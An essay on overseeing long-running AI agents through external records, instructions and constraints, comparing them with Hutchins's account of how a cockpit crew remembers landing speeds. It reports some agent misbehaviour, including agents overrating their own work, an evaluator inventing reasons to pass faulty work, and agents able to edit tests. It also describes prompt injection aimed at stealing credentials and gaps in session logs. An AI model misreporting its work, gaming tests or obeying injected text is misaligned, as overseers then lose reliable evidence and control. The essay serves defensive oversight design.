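# Overseeing AI agents through external records and instruments rather than through the model

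## The parts of an AI agent and where an overseer can look

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that lets it act. The software sends the model text, the model replies with a command such as "run the tests", the software carries out the command and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the code around the model that builds its input, calls its tools and tracks its progress.

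Agents of this kind now work for days or weeks with little human attention. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how sixteen agents at the AI company Anthropic spent two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions in early 2026 writing a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) reports a multi-day run of more than 70 iterations in which agents built a video game. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a smaller operation, in which the developer starts an agent five times a day on eight software projects. The agent sorts bug reports, repairs broken builds and proposes changes, and Holloran decides which changes to accept.

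Nobody watches every step of such work. The people responsible for it can inspect and control the logs, notes, task lists, tests and permissions around the model. They can also try to look inside the model, but this is harder, and many of them have no means of doing it. How much they can learn from the outside depends on what each part of an agent contains.

### One unfinished feature

Suppose an agent maintains a web application for two weeks. On the third day, people can log in, but the user-management feature fails its test. (The example is based on sample files in Anthropic's prompting guide for its 2025 models.) Only some parts of the agent contain the information that this feature is unfinished.

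The weights contain nothing about this particular application. They are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are set during training, and they hold what the model learned about software in general. Operators seldom change them once the model is in use. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that store skills outside the model, attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, an October 2026 post about a method for changing this, still calls deployed models "largely static". The weights are therefore the same on day three as on day one.

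The fact gets into the model only when the harness supplies it as text. While processing that text, the model computes activations, which are intermediate numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one) at every layer of the network. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) collects these numbers from past conversations in an array of size L × |S| × d, where L is the number of layers, |S| the number of tokens in the session, and d the width of each layer. For a model with 40 layers and a width of 4,000, a progress note of 100 tokens yields 16 million numbers. The model's interpretation of "user management: failing" is somewhere among them. They are lost soon after the model finishes its reply unless somebody saves them.

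The text sits in the context window, the limited amount that the model can take into account at once. The window holds the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands, so on day three it contains the error message from the failed test. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent that performance drops as the window fills. To make room, some harnesses replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction, and some delete old command output. Either step can remove the error message while the feature is still broken.

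The window includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers or acts. For example, the agent might write that the user-management test still fails, probably because of yesterday's change to the permissions code.

All of this text is lost when the session ends, unless the harness keeps a copy. Lasting information is kept in artifacts, which are things outside the model that carry information for the agent or limit its actions, and that a person can inspect. The simplest example is a notes file, such as progress.txt in the guide's sample, which lists what the agent has fixed and gives the user-management failures as the next thing to investigate. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can ask to view, create, edit, rename or delete a file, but the developer's own software performs each operation, on storage that the developer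 controls. The developer can therefore read every note and refuse any edit. Anthropic's hosted version can also make a store read-only, and it tracks which agent and session a note came from, according to the company's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

The session log records the same test failure as a past event, along with the time the agent ran the tests. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which the harness adds each event to the log as it happens, and the log is stored outside both the harness and the machine where the agent runs its code. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Because the log is separate from the context window, compaction doesn't alter it, and the agent can retrieve earlier events if the summary omitted something.

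The last item is the test suite, a set of programs that run the application and check how it behaves. It differs from the file tests.json, where the guide's sample lists "user_management" as "failing", because the agent usually wrote that status itself. The suite produces a new result each time somebody runs it, so it is more reliable evidence, provided that the tests are good and nobody has altered them. The guide tells developers to remind the model that removing or editing tests is unacceptable, but the agent can often do so anyway. According to a conference summary by AI Engineer, the Anthropic team kept a list of features in JSON, a structured format, because its models overwrote JSON less often than ordinary text, but the format does not prevent destructive edits either.

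| Part | Who can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company that trained the model; anyone, if it has released them | Whoever holds a copy, by further training |
| Activations | Whoever runs the model, with software that records them | Whoever runs the model, by altering numbers in mid-computation |
| Context window | The operator of the harness | The harness, the user, tool output, and the model by writing |
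| Chain of thought | The operator, where the model's provider shows it in full | The model; the harness can delete it later |
| Notes file | The agent and anyone with access to the storage | The agent and the operator, within set permissions |
| Session log | The operator, and the agent on request | The harness, by adding to it |
| Test suite | Anyone with access to the project | The developers, and the agent unless a permission blocks it |

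A business that rents a model over the internet cannot access what is in the first two rows, which together make up the model's internals. People who do have access still find those numbers hard to understand, and interpreting them is a research field of its own.

### Why a new session starts blank

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. A call changes no weights, and no hidden variable stores information from earlier calls. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around it resends the earlier messages with each call.

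Agents have the same problem on a larger scale, since two weeks of work will not fit into one context window. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic said the main difficulty with long-running agents is that they have to work in separate sessions, each with no memory of the earlier ones. In the compiler project, every session started in a fresh container (a sealed-off computing environment) with no context. Carlini therefore told the agents to keep extensive progress files and update them often. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, so that the other fifteen would leave that task alone.

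The usual remedy is for the agent to set up a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session, then read them at the start of each later session and update them at the end. The memory tool's standard instruction to the model includes the words "ASSUME INTERRUPTION" and a warning that unrecorded progress may be lost. If our agent ends its third-day session without noting that user management fails, it can find out on the fourth day only by running the tests, rereading the code or searching the log.

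Engineers write these files to help the agent, and the overseer gets to read them as a by-product, so a better model can leave the overseer with fewer documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, tended to wrap up its work early as the context window filled, so an engineer at Anthropic had the harness clear the window completely and start a fresh agent from a structured handoff. The next model, Opus 4.5, largely lacked this habit. The engineer dropped the resets and let one session run through the whole build with automatic compaction, which made the handoff unnecessary.

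While the weights stay fixed, though, anything an agent learns while working has to be stored as text somewhere. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) compare such an agent to a person who keeps a diary and benefits from its lessons only when consulting it. They regard this as a weakness, because the model's competence without the diary never grows. For an overseer it is mostly an advantage, because removing a note removes its lesson from the next session. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives some evidence that the lessons are in the text. With an external memory and unchanged weights, its agents solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed, and notes built up with one model also helped another.

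This could change. Suri and Manocha convert the activations from past sessions into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the model uses when it answers later questions. They tested the adapter alongside a store of verbatim excerpts, on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. It raised accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points on questions for which the store did not return the relevant passage. It still added 4 or 5 points when the store returned exactly the right passage, so the adapter carried something that the excerpts did not. If large commercial agents start to learn this way, there will be no readable copy of part of what they learn from their work.

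### The chain of thought, on the border

Anyone who has the chain of thought can read it, as with a notes file, but it originates differently. The model generates it one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next, so the text is part of the computation that leads to an action. An overseer has reason to read it because reasoning the model needs to reach its answer has to pass through the text. The text may still be incomplete, since the activations behind each token may carry considerations that are never put into words.

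What a model writes can also differ from what it does without any concealment. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that write out a correct algorithm and then fail to follow it, and models that play a board game against themselves, lose track of the pieces, and give a plausible reason for a move that does not fit the position. The experiments they cite date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may make these mistakes less often. Even so, the model generates its stated reasons, whereas the harness records each command in the session log regardless of the reason the model gave.

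According to Anthropic, a harness may also cut old reasoning from the context window to save space. An overseer who wants to read that reasoning later has to arrange beforehand for the harness to store it.

### Finding out, judging, correcting

An agent's overseer has to find out what the agent is doing and why, judge whether its work and conduct are acceptable, and correct or stop the agent when they are not.

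Artifacts are good evidence of what an agent did. The log shows that the agent ran the user-management test on day three and spent day four on something else. It is harder to establish why it moved on. It may have ranked another job higher, or the test failure may have dropped out of its context window. Comparing the log with the text the harness actually sent would help distinguish these two explanations, but it would help much less if the agent avoided the feature for a reason it never wrote down.

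Judging an agent's work requires a standard that does not come from the agent. In the experiments at Anthropic, agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. One agent, asked to build a program for making video games, delivered one that looked right when opened, but the characters on the screen did not respond to the controls. A second agent, assigned to click through the running program, caught faults like this, though early versions found real problems and then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. The engineer fixed this without examining the model's internals, by reading the evaluator's logs, looking for places where its verdicts differed from a human's, and rewriting its instructions.

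Tests have limits as a standard. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini ran on it, but the code it produced with every optimisation on was less efficient than the code the established compiler GCC produced with every optimisation off. It also called GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini warns that when people see an autonomous system pass its tests, they can easily assume the work is finished, which it seldom is.

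Correction through artifacts is often easy. Holloran can decline a proposed change, and a developer can restore yesterday's version of the code, rewrite the progress file or withdraw a permission. These measures repair the piece of work or the conditions for the next one. If the agent tends to mark features as finished too early, it will still do so in the next session, because that session uses the same weights. A standing instruction may keep the tendency in check, but removing the tendency requires changing the model.

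The question is for which of these tasks an overseer can rely on artifacts, and for which somebody must examine the model's internals. It draws on research on human teams, especially distributed cognition, which studies remembering and reasoning as work that people and their instruments do together. It also draws on the work of engineers who began keeping logs and progress files because long-running agents lost track of what they were doing without them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) brings these two lines of work close together. It takes up the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that a shopping list doesn't enlarge its owner's memory but turns a problem of recall into one of recognition, and it applies this to an agent's memory files. The paper is mainly about how such aids affect the agent's reliability. An overseer also needs to know how much a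 person can learn about the agent by reading those files.

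## How instruments and records carry memory for a cockpit crew

An airliner coming in to land is a small, complete example of distributed cognition. Edwin Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) traces how the numbers a crew needs during the descent pass from one instrument or piece of paper to the next. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist with a commercial pilot's certificate, had by then observed crews from inside the cockpit on more than 100 flights. The paper gives a "somewhat stylized" account of the procedure in an airline's manual for the MD-80, a mid-sized jet, rather than describing one of those flights, because the technical detail of a real case would overwhelm readers who don't fly.

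A wing shaped for fast flight cannot hold an aeroplane up at landing speed. The crew therefore extends slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back, which enlarge the wing and let the aeroplane fly more slowly. Each setting has a minimum manoeuvring speed, below which the aeroplane is too close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Fast air strains the flaps, so the crew can't extend everything early and has to wait until the aeroplane has slowed nearly to the minimum for its current setting. The crew also needs a reference speed for landing. All these speeds depend on the aeroplane's weight, which differs from flight to flight, so memorising one set would not be enough.

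### From a weight to four markers

About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is little else to do, the pilot who is not flying looks at the fuel quantity indicator. In Hutchins's example, it shows a gross weight of 121,600 pounds. The pilot takes a booklet with a card for each weight, usually in steps of 2,000 pounds, and opens it to the card for 122,000. The card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats out, and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying repeats them. Each pilot then slides four black pointers, which pilots call speed bugs, along the rim of an airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128.

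The weight and the speeds are on the same card, so a pilot who picks the card with the right weight gets the right speeds without doing any arithmetic.

Ten to fifteen minutes later the aeroplane begins to slow, and the needle on the dial moves counter-clockwise towards the first bug. As it nears 227, the pilot flying calls for the slats. The other pilot should check that the speed suits the setting before moving the handle to the matching label. They do the same as the needle approaches each later bug. On the final approach they go through a checklist that includes the bugs. Each pilot compares the bugs on one dial with those on the other and with the card, and says something like "Set on the left and cross-checked". At 500 feet the pilot not flying calls out the height, the difference from the target speed and the rate of descent. "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down" means four knots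 above the target speed and descending at 700 feet a minute. By then the pilot flying needs to look at many other things, and can hear the speed instead of reading it from the dial.

| Information | Medium | How long it lasts | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aeroplane's present weight | A display on the centre panel | It changes continuously | Both pilots |
| The speeds for every likely weight | The printed booklet | The working life of the aeroplane | Whoever opens it |
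| The weight the crew chose, with its speeds | The booklet, open at one card | Until somebody turns the page | Both pilots |
| The chosen speeds | Speech | As long as the words take | Whoever is listening |
| The chosen speeds, as places on a scale | Four bugs on each of two dials | This approach | The pilot at that dial; the other by looking across |
| The chosen speeds, perhaps | Each pilot's memory | Unknown | That pilot alone |

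Every row of the table describes a representational state, which is the way information is recorded in a medium at a given moment. The open card and the four bugs are different representational states of the same speeds. Hutchins calls the whole process a memory because the crew creates these states inside the cockpit, keeps them, and later uses them to organise its actions.

### Why the bugs are not a memory aid

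Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call speed bugs memory aids, as people commonly do. Without bugs, a pilot would have to remember the number 152 and the flap setting that goes with it, read the needle's value off the scale and compare the two numbers. With the bugs in place, the pilot looks to see whether the needle has nearly reached the marker. The pilot's memory is no better than before, but the task no longer requires recalling the numbers. The speeds are still available when the crew needs them, so Hutchins attributes the remembering to the cockpit, by which he means the pilots, cards, dials and speech together.

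Hutchins's encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Artifacts* applies the same reasoning to writing in general, in line with Norman's remark about the shopping list. It adds that people tend to get better at the skills they use with an artifact, while the skills it replaces may weaken.

The claim about the bugs is a little too strong. The crew rehearse the speeds several times by choosing the card, saying the numbers, hearing them and setting the pointers, and Hutchins accepts that this may fix the numbers in a pilot's memory. Observation can't show how good such memories are or how long they last. But the crew can fly the approach without relying on these memories, which is enough for the argument.

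The form of a representation matters as well as its content. Hutchins, in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, reports that when manufacturers began to replace the round airspeed dial with a moving tape of numbers, many pilots were uncomfortable with the tape but had difficulty explaining why. The tape showed the airspeed accurately, so listing the information in each cockpit would not have revealed a difference between the two instruments. But on the dial, pilots could see even from the corner of an eye where the needle stood in the whole range of operating speeds, and they could not do this with the tape. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, add that pilots using the dial only rarely think of speed as a number.

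### What an observer can see

A unit of analysis is whatever a researcher treats as a single system to explain what it does. Psychologists usually choose one person. Hollan and colleagues argue that the unit should depend on the process under study, and that one person is sometimes the right unit and sometimes too large or too small. To explain how landing speeds are remembered, Hutchins uses the cockpit as the unit.

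Suppose air traffic control tells a crew to be 10,000 feet lower by the time it reaches a point 30 nautical miles ahead. In an older jet, the pilot works out the required rate of descent, mostly mentally, by first dividing the distance by the ground speed to find the time left. At 360 knots the aeroplane covers six nautical miles a minute, so it has five minutes and must descend at 2,000 feet a minute. Newer Boeing cockpits have a moving map with a green arc that marks where the aeroplane will reach the selected altitude at its present rate of descent. The pilot adjusts the descent until the arc falls short of the point. As Hutchins observes, the computer doesn't represent the instruction to reach that altitude by that point, and the pilot hasn't worked out a rate. Studying only the pilot or only the computer would miss how the crew solves the problem.

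Treating the whole cockpit as the unit of study also changes what counts as evidence. Psychologists who study one person have to infer what is in that person's head from behavior in situations they set up. In a cockpit, much of what is inside the system is visible. An observer can read the open card, see where the speed bugs are set, hear the call for slats and trace the speeds from one medium to the next without a theory of how brains store numbers. The observer still has to infer what the pilots remember.

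An overseer who treats an AI agent as just the model has little to examine except the model's internals, but much of the system becomes readable when the agent is taken to include the model's notes, log, tests and permissions. The model itself is no easier to understand, so the overseer gains only as far as these other parts explain what the agent does.

Readable copies also help people catch errors. Hutchins notes that detecting an error requires comparing at least two representations of the same thing. In the late 1980s a large airline introduced a procedure in which one pilot sets a target altitude, announces it and points at the display until the other reads the figure aloud. By Hutchins's count, this raised the number of chances to notice a mistake from four to eight.

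Comparing copies can't reveal a mistake in the source they share. Suppose the pilot accidentally opens the booklet at 132,000 pounds for a lighter aeroplane, and everybody then copies the speeds correctly. The two dials will agree with each other and with the card, and the checklist item will pass. To find the mistake, someone has to look at the weight display, a few inches above the card, or feel that the speeds are too high for such a light aeroplane. The display is an independent check on the card because its errors have a different source. The second dial isn't independent of the card, but it can reveal a pointer that one pilot has set wrongly.

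An observer learns more about what information is available to the pilots than about what they take in. Hutchins says it is probably impossible to predict how many extra checks a crew will make, since this depends on how much time they have and whether they sense that things are going well. An agent's session log is better than the observer's view in one respect, because it can show each time the agent opened a file. The agent may still not have used what it opened.

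### What the pilots still have to know

The four black pointers have no labels, so nothing on the dial shows that the one at 152 goes with flaps at 15 degrees. The pilots learn to see the rim of the dial as a series of regions, one for each wing setting, with a danger region below the last. Hutchins states that once the pointers are in place, the pilots can do without the numbers but must remember what each pointer means.

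They have other work to do as well. They carry each speed in mind between reading the card and moving the pointer, and transposed digits are probably the most frequent mistake at this step. Some tick marks on the scale have no number beside them, so the pilots have to count. Over the years they also learn roughly what speeds to expect for a given weight, which is how they might notice a wrong card. (They have even found that one marker is the right width to serve as a ruler for small errors in speed, which its designers never intended.)

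An observer needs some of this knowledge too, because a passenger in the observer's seat would see the same representations but understand very few of them. Hutchins had completed the airline training course for the Boeing 747-400 and the ground schools for two other aircraft, and Hollan and colleagues say there is no substitute for technical expertise in the work under study.

For an AI agent, the corresponding knowledge is in the weights. The word "failing" beside user_management in the status file leads to repairs only if the model treats it as a reason to make them. A person who reads the file will usually understand the word the same way, but nothing in the file guarantees that they will.

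The external description still narrows down what can be happening inside. Hutchins describes the cards and dials before the pilots' minds because this shows which tasks are left for the minds to do. An overseer of an AI agent can sometimes narrow the possibilities further. A pilot may remember the speeds as well as read them on the dial, but a model with fixed weights starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so whatever it knows about yesterday's work must have come from the files, the log or some other input.

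### Norman's cognitive artifacts and Otto's notebook

People often confuse distributed cognition with Norman's notion of a cognitive artifact, a thing such as a calendar or a shopping list that people make to help them think. Norman argues in *The Power of Representation* that the unaided mind is much overrated and that people owe their real powers to the external aids they invent. On this view the person does the thinking, and the practical question is how to design the aids. Hutchins is more interested in the whole activity. *Cognitive Artifacts* concludes that the term refers to a category of processes more than a category of objects. For example, Micronesian navigators use the night sky as a compass, though nobody made it. The entry also notes that Norman came to include proverbs and mnemonics, which are in the head. An overseer cannot inspect those, so "artifact" here means only external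 things that people make to help them think.

The other idea is the extended mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers imagine a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He and a woman called Inga both hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Otto looks up the address in his notebook, Inga recalls it, and both walk to 53rd Street. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto already believed it too, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They then imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who walks to 51st Street because his notebook gives that address. On this account, the two men have different beliefs even though their brain states are the same.

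Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's:

- He rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They consider the last feature debatable. They also ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had tampered with, and say such questions may have no categorical answer.

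Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, contrasts Hutchins's approach with the extended mind, which always has one person at its centre. In Hutchins's longer study, of navigation on a navy ship, two sailors take bearings on landmarks, another writes them in a log, and another draws the lines on a chart. Together they work out the ship's position, and no single person is obviously in control of the process. Blomberg also attributes to Hutchins the claim that a team with its equipment can have goals and memory of its own, which believers in the extended mind can reject.

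The pilots also differ from Otto in that he trusts his notebook automatically, while they have a checklist item meant to make them briefly doubt the bugs. The bugs may therefore fail the test for being part of a pilot's mind, but Hutchins's account of the landing doesn't depend on their passing it. An AI agent that trusted its notes as Otto does would be easy to predict from the notes and easy to correct by editing them, but an intruder who could write to the notes could steer it just as easily.

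Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, put a language model in Otto's place. They loaded 58 of Clark's publications into a database and wrote software that added the most relevant passages to each question before sending it to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They asked 20 questions with the database and without it. To their surprise, the model answered some of them nearly as well without the database once they had told it to impersonate Clark. Its training data probably included Clark's work, so a good answer did not prove that the model had used the passages. They accept that if the model ignored the passages, there would be little reason to count the database as part of its memory.

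Smart and colleagues think their model did use the passages. For example, it connected a puzzle called the Dark Room Problem with Clark's theory of the brain only when it had the passages. But the lead author doubts that the system resembles Otto, because separate software decided when to look things up. Not all the co-authors think this matters. An agent that chooses when to open its own notes file is closer to Otto in this respect.

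### Coupled to a mind or part of one

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010) with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They object that Clark infers that a notebook is part of a thinker's mind from the fact that the two interact closely. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. For example, nerve cells make a muscle contract, but they are not part of the muscle.

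Adams and Aizawa argue that deciding what belongs to a mind requires an account of what makes a process cognitive. Their own account requires content that doesn't derive from a convention. Brain states have their meaning without any agreement, but a warning light means what people agreed it means, and the same is clearly true of the bugs on an airspeed dial. Adams and Aizawa also doubt that a single science could cover both brains and tools, since tools work on an open-ended variety of principles.

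In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that nobody supposes the pencil thinks. A single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, yet it is part of a system that does. Clark says the question is what kind of coupling makes a thing part of such a system, and Otto's conditions were an attempt to answer it. This rebuts the joke but doesn't show that Otto's conditions are the right ones. Someone who thinks that being part of a mind depends on a thing's own nature has no reason to accept them.

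In *Against 'distributed cognition'* (2008), the sociologist Graham Button criticises the whole approach, including its vocabulary. According to a summary in the blog post *as against distributed cognition or* (2016), Button is already sceptical of theories that give everyday words such as "memory" and "plan" technical meanings drawn from computing, and thinks that extending this usage from the mind to the outside world compounds the mistake. Blomberg cites an earlier review by Button, among others, for the related charge that the wider concept of cognition is arbitrary and redundant, since the social sciences already have ways of studying organisations.

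Button has a point, because one can describe the whole landing without the word "memory". A pilot picks a card, both pilots set their pointers, and later they extend the flaps as the needle reaches them. Hutchins's vocabulary is useful mainly because it prompts an investigator to ask what information each object holds, for how long and for whom. Those questions are also worth asking about an agent's files, whether or not the files count as memory.

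### What an overseer needs to be true

An overseer can concede nearly all of this and still have a reason to read the files, which is that the agent would behave differently if its artifacts had different contents. This causal claim can be true even if a notes file isn't part of the agent's mind, or the agent has no mind. Adams and Aizawa don't dispute causal claims of this kind, since the fallacy they describe begins with a real coupling. The philosopher Robert Rupert, whom Blomberg quotes, holds that thinking depends "very heavily" on external props without extending into them. Blomberg likewise sees no problem in tracing representational states through a workplace to understand the work and its technology. In the muscle example, a doctor can prevent the contraction by blocking the nerve, even though the nerve isn't part of the muscle.

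However, the weaker claim is less useful to an overseer. If an agent's notes were its beliefs, as Otto's are supposed to be, an overseer could read its beliefs by reading the notes. If the notes only cause its behaviour, someone has to show that they affect that agent as expected. Hutchins could rely on regulations, training and years of watching crews, and he never saw a crew fail to compute and set the approach speeds, but a newly released model has no comparable record.

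To test whether a record guides behavior, the Twin Otto case suggests changing the notebook, keeping everything inside his head the same, and seeing where he walks. An engineer can run this test on a model, though not on a person, by starting two sessions with the same weights, one with a progress file that lists user management as failing and one with a file that lists it as passing. The engineer has to repeat the comparison many times because the same model can act differently from run to run. If the agent works on user management equally often in both cases, the entry in the file isn't causing it to do so.

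Even when a file clearly has an effect, the agent may also get the same information from somewhere else. Moving the bugs on one dial would not remove the speeds from the cockpit, because the card and the other dial still show them. This duplication protects the crew, but it makes it harder for an overseer to stop an agent from using a piece of information. The experiment with Clark's writings suggests that one of the copies may be in the model's weights.

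Clark and Chalmers explain Otto's walk to the museum by his belief that it was on 53rd Street and his desire to go there, but his notebook contains only the address. Someone who had read every page could say where Otto would go if he wanted to visit the museum, but would not know that he wanted to. An overseer is in much the same position when an agent drops a feature for a reason it never wrote down.

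## Records, instructions and constraints

Artifacts differ in how much they limit what an agent can do. Suppose the agent that maintains the web application is starting its fourth day. The session log shows that the user-management test failed the day before. The agent's standing instructions, kept in a file, are to repair failing tests before building anything new. A permission setting prevents it from releasing the application to customers until a person approves. The agent might never open the log, and it might read the instructions and build something new anyway, but it can't release the application without approval.

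The log is a record, which holds information about what happened or how things stand. A record informs whoever reads it but has no effect on an agent that doesn't read it. The file holds instructions, which work only if the agent reads, understands and follows them. The permission setting is a constraint, which makes some actions impossible even if the agent disagrees with it or doesn't know it exists.

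Zhou and colleagues divide the same material by the work it saves the model. With memory, the model doesn't have to reconstruct past events; with skills, it doesn't have to work out a procedure again; and with protocols, it doesn't have to improvise how to communicate with other software. That division suits an engineer who wants a reliable agent, but an overseer needs to know what would make an artifact fail. Software that rejects badly formed requests, for example, fails for different reasons than a file of instructions for writing them correctly.

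Some products use an instruction and a constraint for the same purpose. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* explains how Amazon's cloud business lets agents use passwords without reading them. The agent receives a guidance file with instructions to write a reference to the password. A separate program replaces the reference with the real value when it runs the command. A hook, a small program that runs before each tool call, blocks commands that would fetch the password itself, even if the agent forgets the guidance.

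### Moving a rule from the head into the world

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, measured what happens when people no longer have to remember a rule because the objects in front of them enforce it. NASA's aviation-safety programme paid for the work through a grant to Norman and Hutchins. The experiments used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player rearranges three objects of different sizes among three places. Their version had three rules:

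- One at a time: the player moves a single object on each turn.
- Lifting: only the largest object in a place may leave it.
- Landing: an object may go only to a place where it will be the largest.

In the main experiment, 18 students each played a waitress and solved three versions of the puzzle in random order. One version used oranges on plates. Nothing prevented an illegal move, so the students had to memorise all three rules. Another used "donuts", rings stacked on poles. Only the top ring could come off, so the students didn't need to know the lifting rule. The third used full cups of coffee. A student couldn't move a cup that had another on top of it, and putting a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, so the students only had to learn the rule about moving one cup at a time.

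The experimenters told the students only the rules they had to memorise, and the students had to recite these twice without a mistake before starting. The underlying puzzle was always the same, and the shortest solution took seven moves. Zhang (1991), in *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task*, gives the averages for what appears to be the same experiment:

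| Version | Rules to memorise | Time in seconds | Moves | Errors per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 3 | 131.0 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Donuts | 2 | 83.0 | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Coffee | 1 | 53.9 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The students took less than half as long with the coffee as with the oranges. The evidence for a steady gain with each rule is weaker, because the differences between donuts and coffee could be due to chance, and between oranges and donuts only the difference in errors was statistically significant. Every error broke a memorised rule. Afterwards, few students could state the rules that the cups had enforced.

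Zhang and Norman suggest that students could check the enforced rules by looking, which left them more working memory for planning. The cups may also have made it easier to see a good strategy, putting the smallest object in its final place first. Students did this in 16 of the 18 coffee games but only 11 of the 18 orange games.

Two companion experiments, with 24 students each, varied the number of rules from one to four. When students had to memorise all the rules, the time per required move was 2.3 seconds with one rule, 8.8 with two, 21.5 with three and 18.5 with four. When the objects enforced every rule except the one-at-a-time rule, the times were 2.5, 6.9, 9.0 and 12.5 seconds, and nobody made an error. Enforced rules were easier to follow than memorised ones, but adding more of them still slowed people down.

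The gain in speed is more informative than the absence of errors, because the students couldn't break a rule when the objects made breaking it impossible. The students were also trying to obey the rules, so the experiments show how constraints help a willing player who forgets things. They don't test a player who wants to cheat.

The coffee version would not have stopped a student from cheating by putting a small cup on a larger one. The students refrained because they knew that a waitress shouldn't spill coffee. Zhang and Norman acknowledge that this rule rests on cultural knowledge rather than physics. It is closer to an instruction the students already knew than to a physical constraint.

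Even the physical rules depended on other rules. The poles enforced the lifting rule only as long as the player followed the memorised rule of taking one ring at a time. The cover story also limited players to one hand and three plates, because otherwise they could hold an object in the spare hand or set it down on the table, and so get round both the lifting and the landing rule. A constraint doesn't prevent a result that can be reached in another way, and an agent that can run any command on a computer has many other ways.

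### How Anthropic took an agent apart

Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs agents for other companies. In the first design, Anthropic's engineers put the harness, the session log, the files the agent worked on and the credentials (the keys and access tokens that let it use outside services) in one container. If the container failed, the log was lost. If an agent got stuck, the engineers could see only a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network message and a dead container looked the same. To learn more, they had to go inside the container, but because it often held customers' data, in practice they couldn't debug it.

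They then separated the parts. A session in the new design works as follows:

1. The harness, now outside the container, calls the model and adds each event to the separate log.
2. When the model asks to run a command, the harness passes the request to a sandbox, a container used only for running the agent's code. The request has the form execute(name, input) → string, meaning that the harness sends the name of a tool and some input, and gets text back.
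3. If the sandbox dies, the harness reports this to the model as an ordinary tool error. If the model decides to try again, the harness can start a new sandbox from a standard recipe.
4. If the model wants to use an outside service, its request goes to a proxy, a program that acts as go-between. The proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from a separate vault, and calls the service. The credential never reaches the sandbox or the harness.

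The sandbox is a constraint because it limits which files and processes the agent's code can access. The customer can tighten it by listing the internet addresses the code may contact. The vault and the proxy together are another constraint. The instructions are in the system prompt, the standing text that the customer writes for the agent.

The log is more trustworthy as a record because the harness can only add to it and code in the sandbox can't access it. These constraints protect the log from the agent but not from the account's owner. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, customers can delete sessions at any time.

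The log also has gaps. Anthropic's list of event types includes one that signals progress in the model's thinking but does not contain the thoughts. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an April 2026 security review by hi120ki, found that the session history recorded every tool call with its arguments and result, but nothing about the processes those calls started. If the agent installs a malicious package, the log will show the command that installed it but not the files that the package then opened.

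### Why the keys are out of reach

The engineers' main worry about credentials was prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or file and the model takes it as an instruction. In the first design, the tokens were in the model's own environment, so an attacker only had to get the model to read them there. The attacker could then use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work to do.

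A common precaution is to limit what a token can do, for example to reading a single project. Anthropic's engineers call this an obvious mitigation but object that it relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, while Claude keeps getting more capable. Whoever sets the limits has to predict every harmful use of the remaining permissions. Keeping the token away from the agent's code doesn't require this prediction, because even a more capable agent can't use a token it doesn't have.

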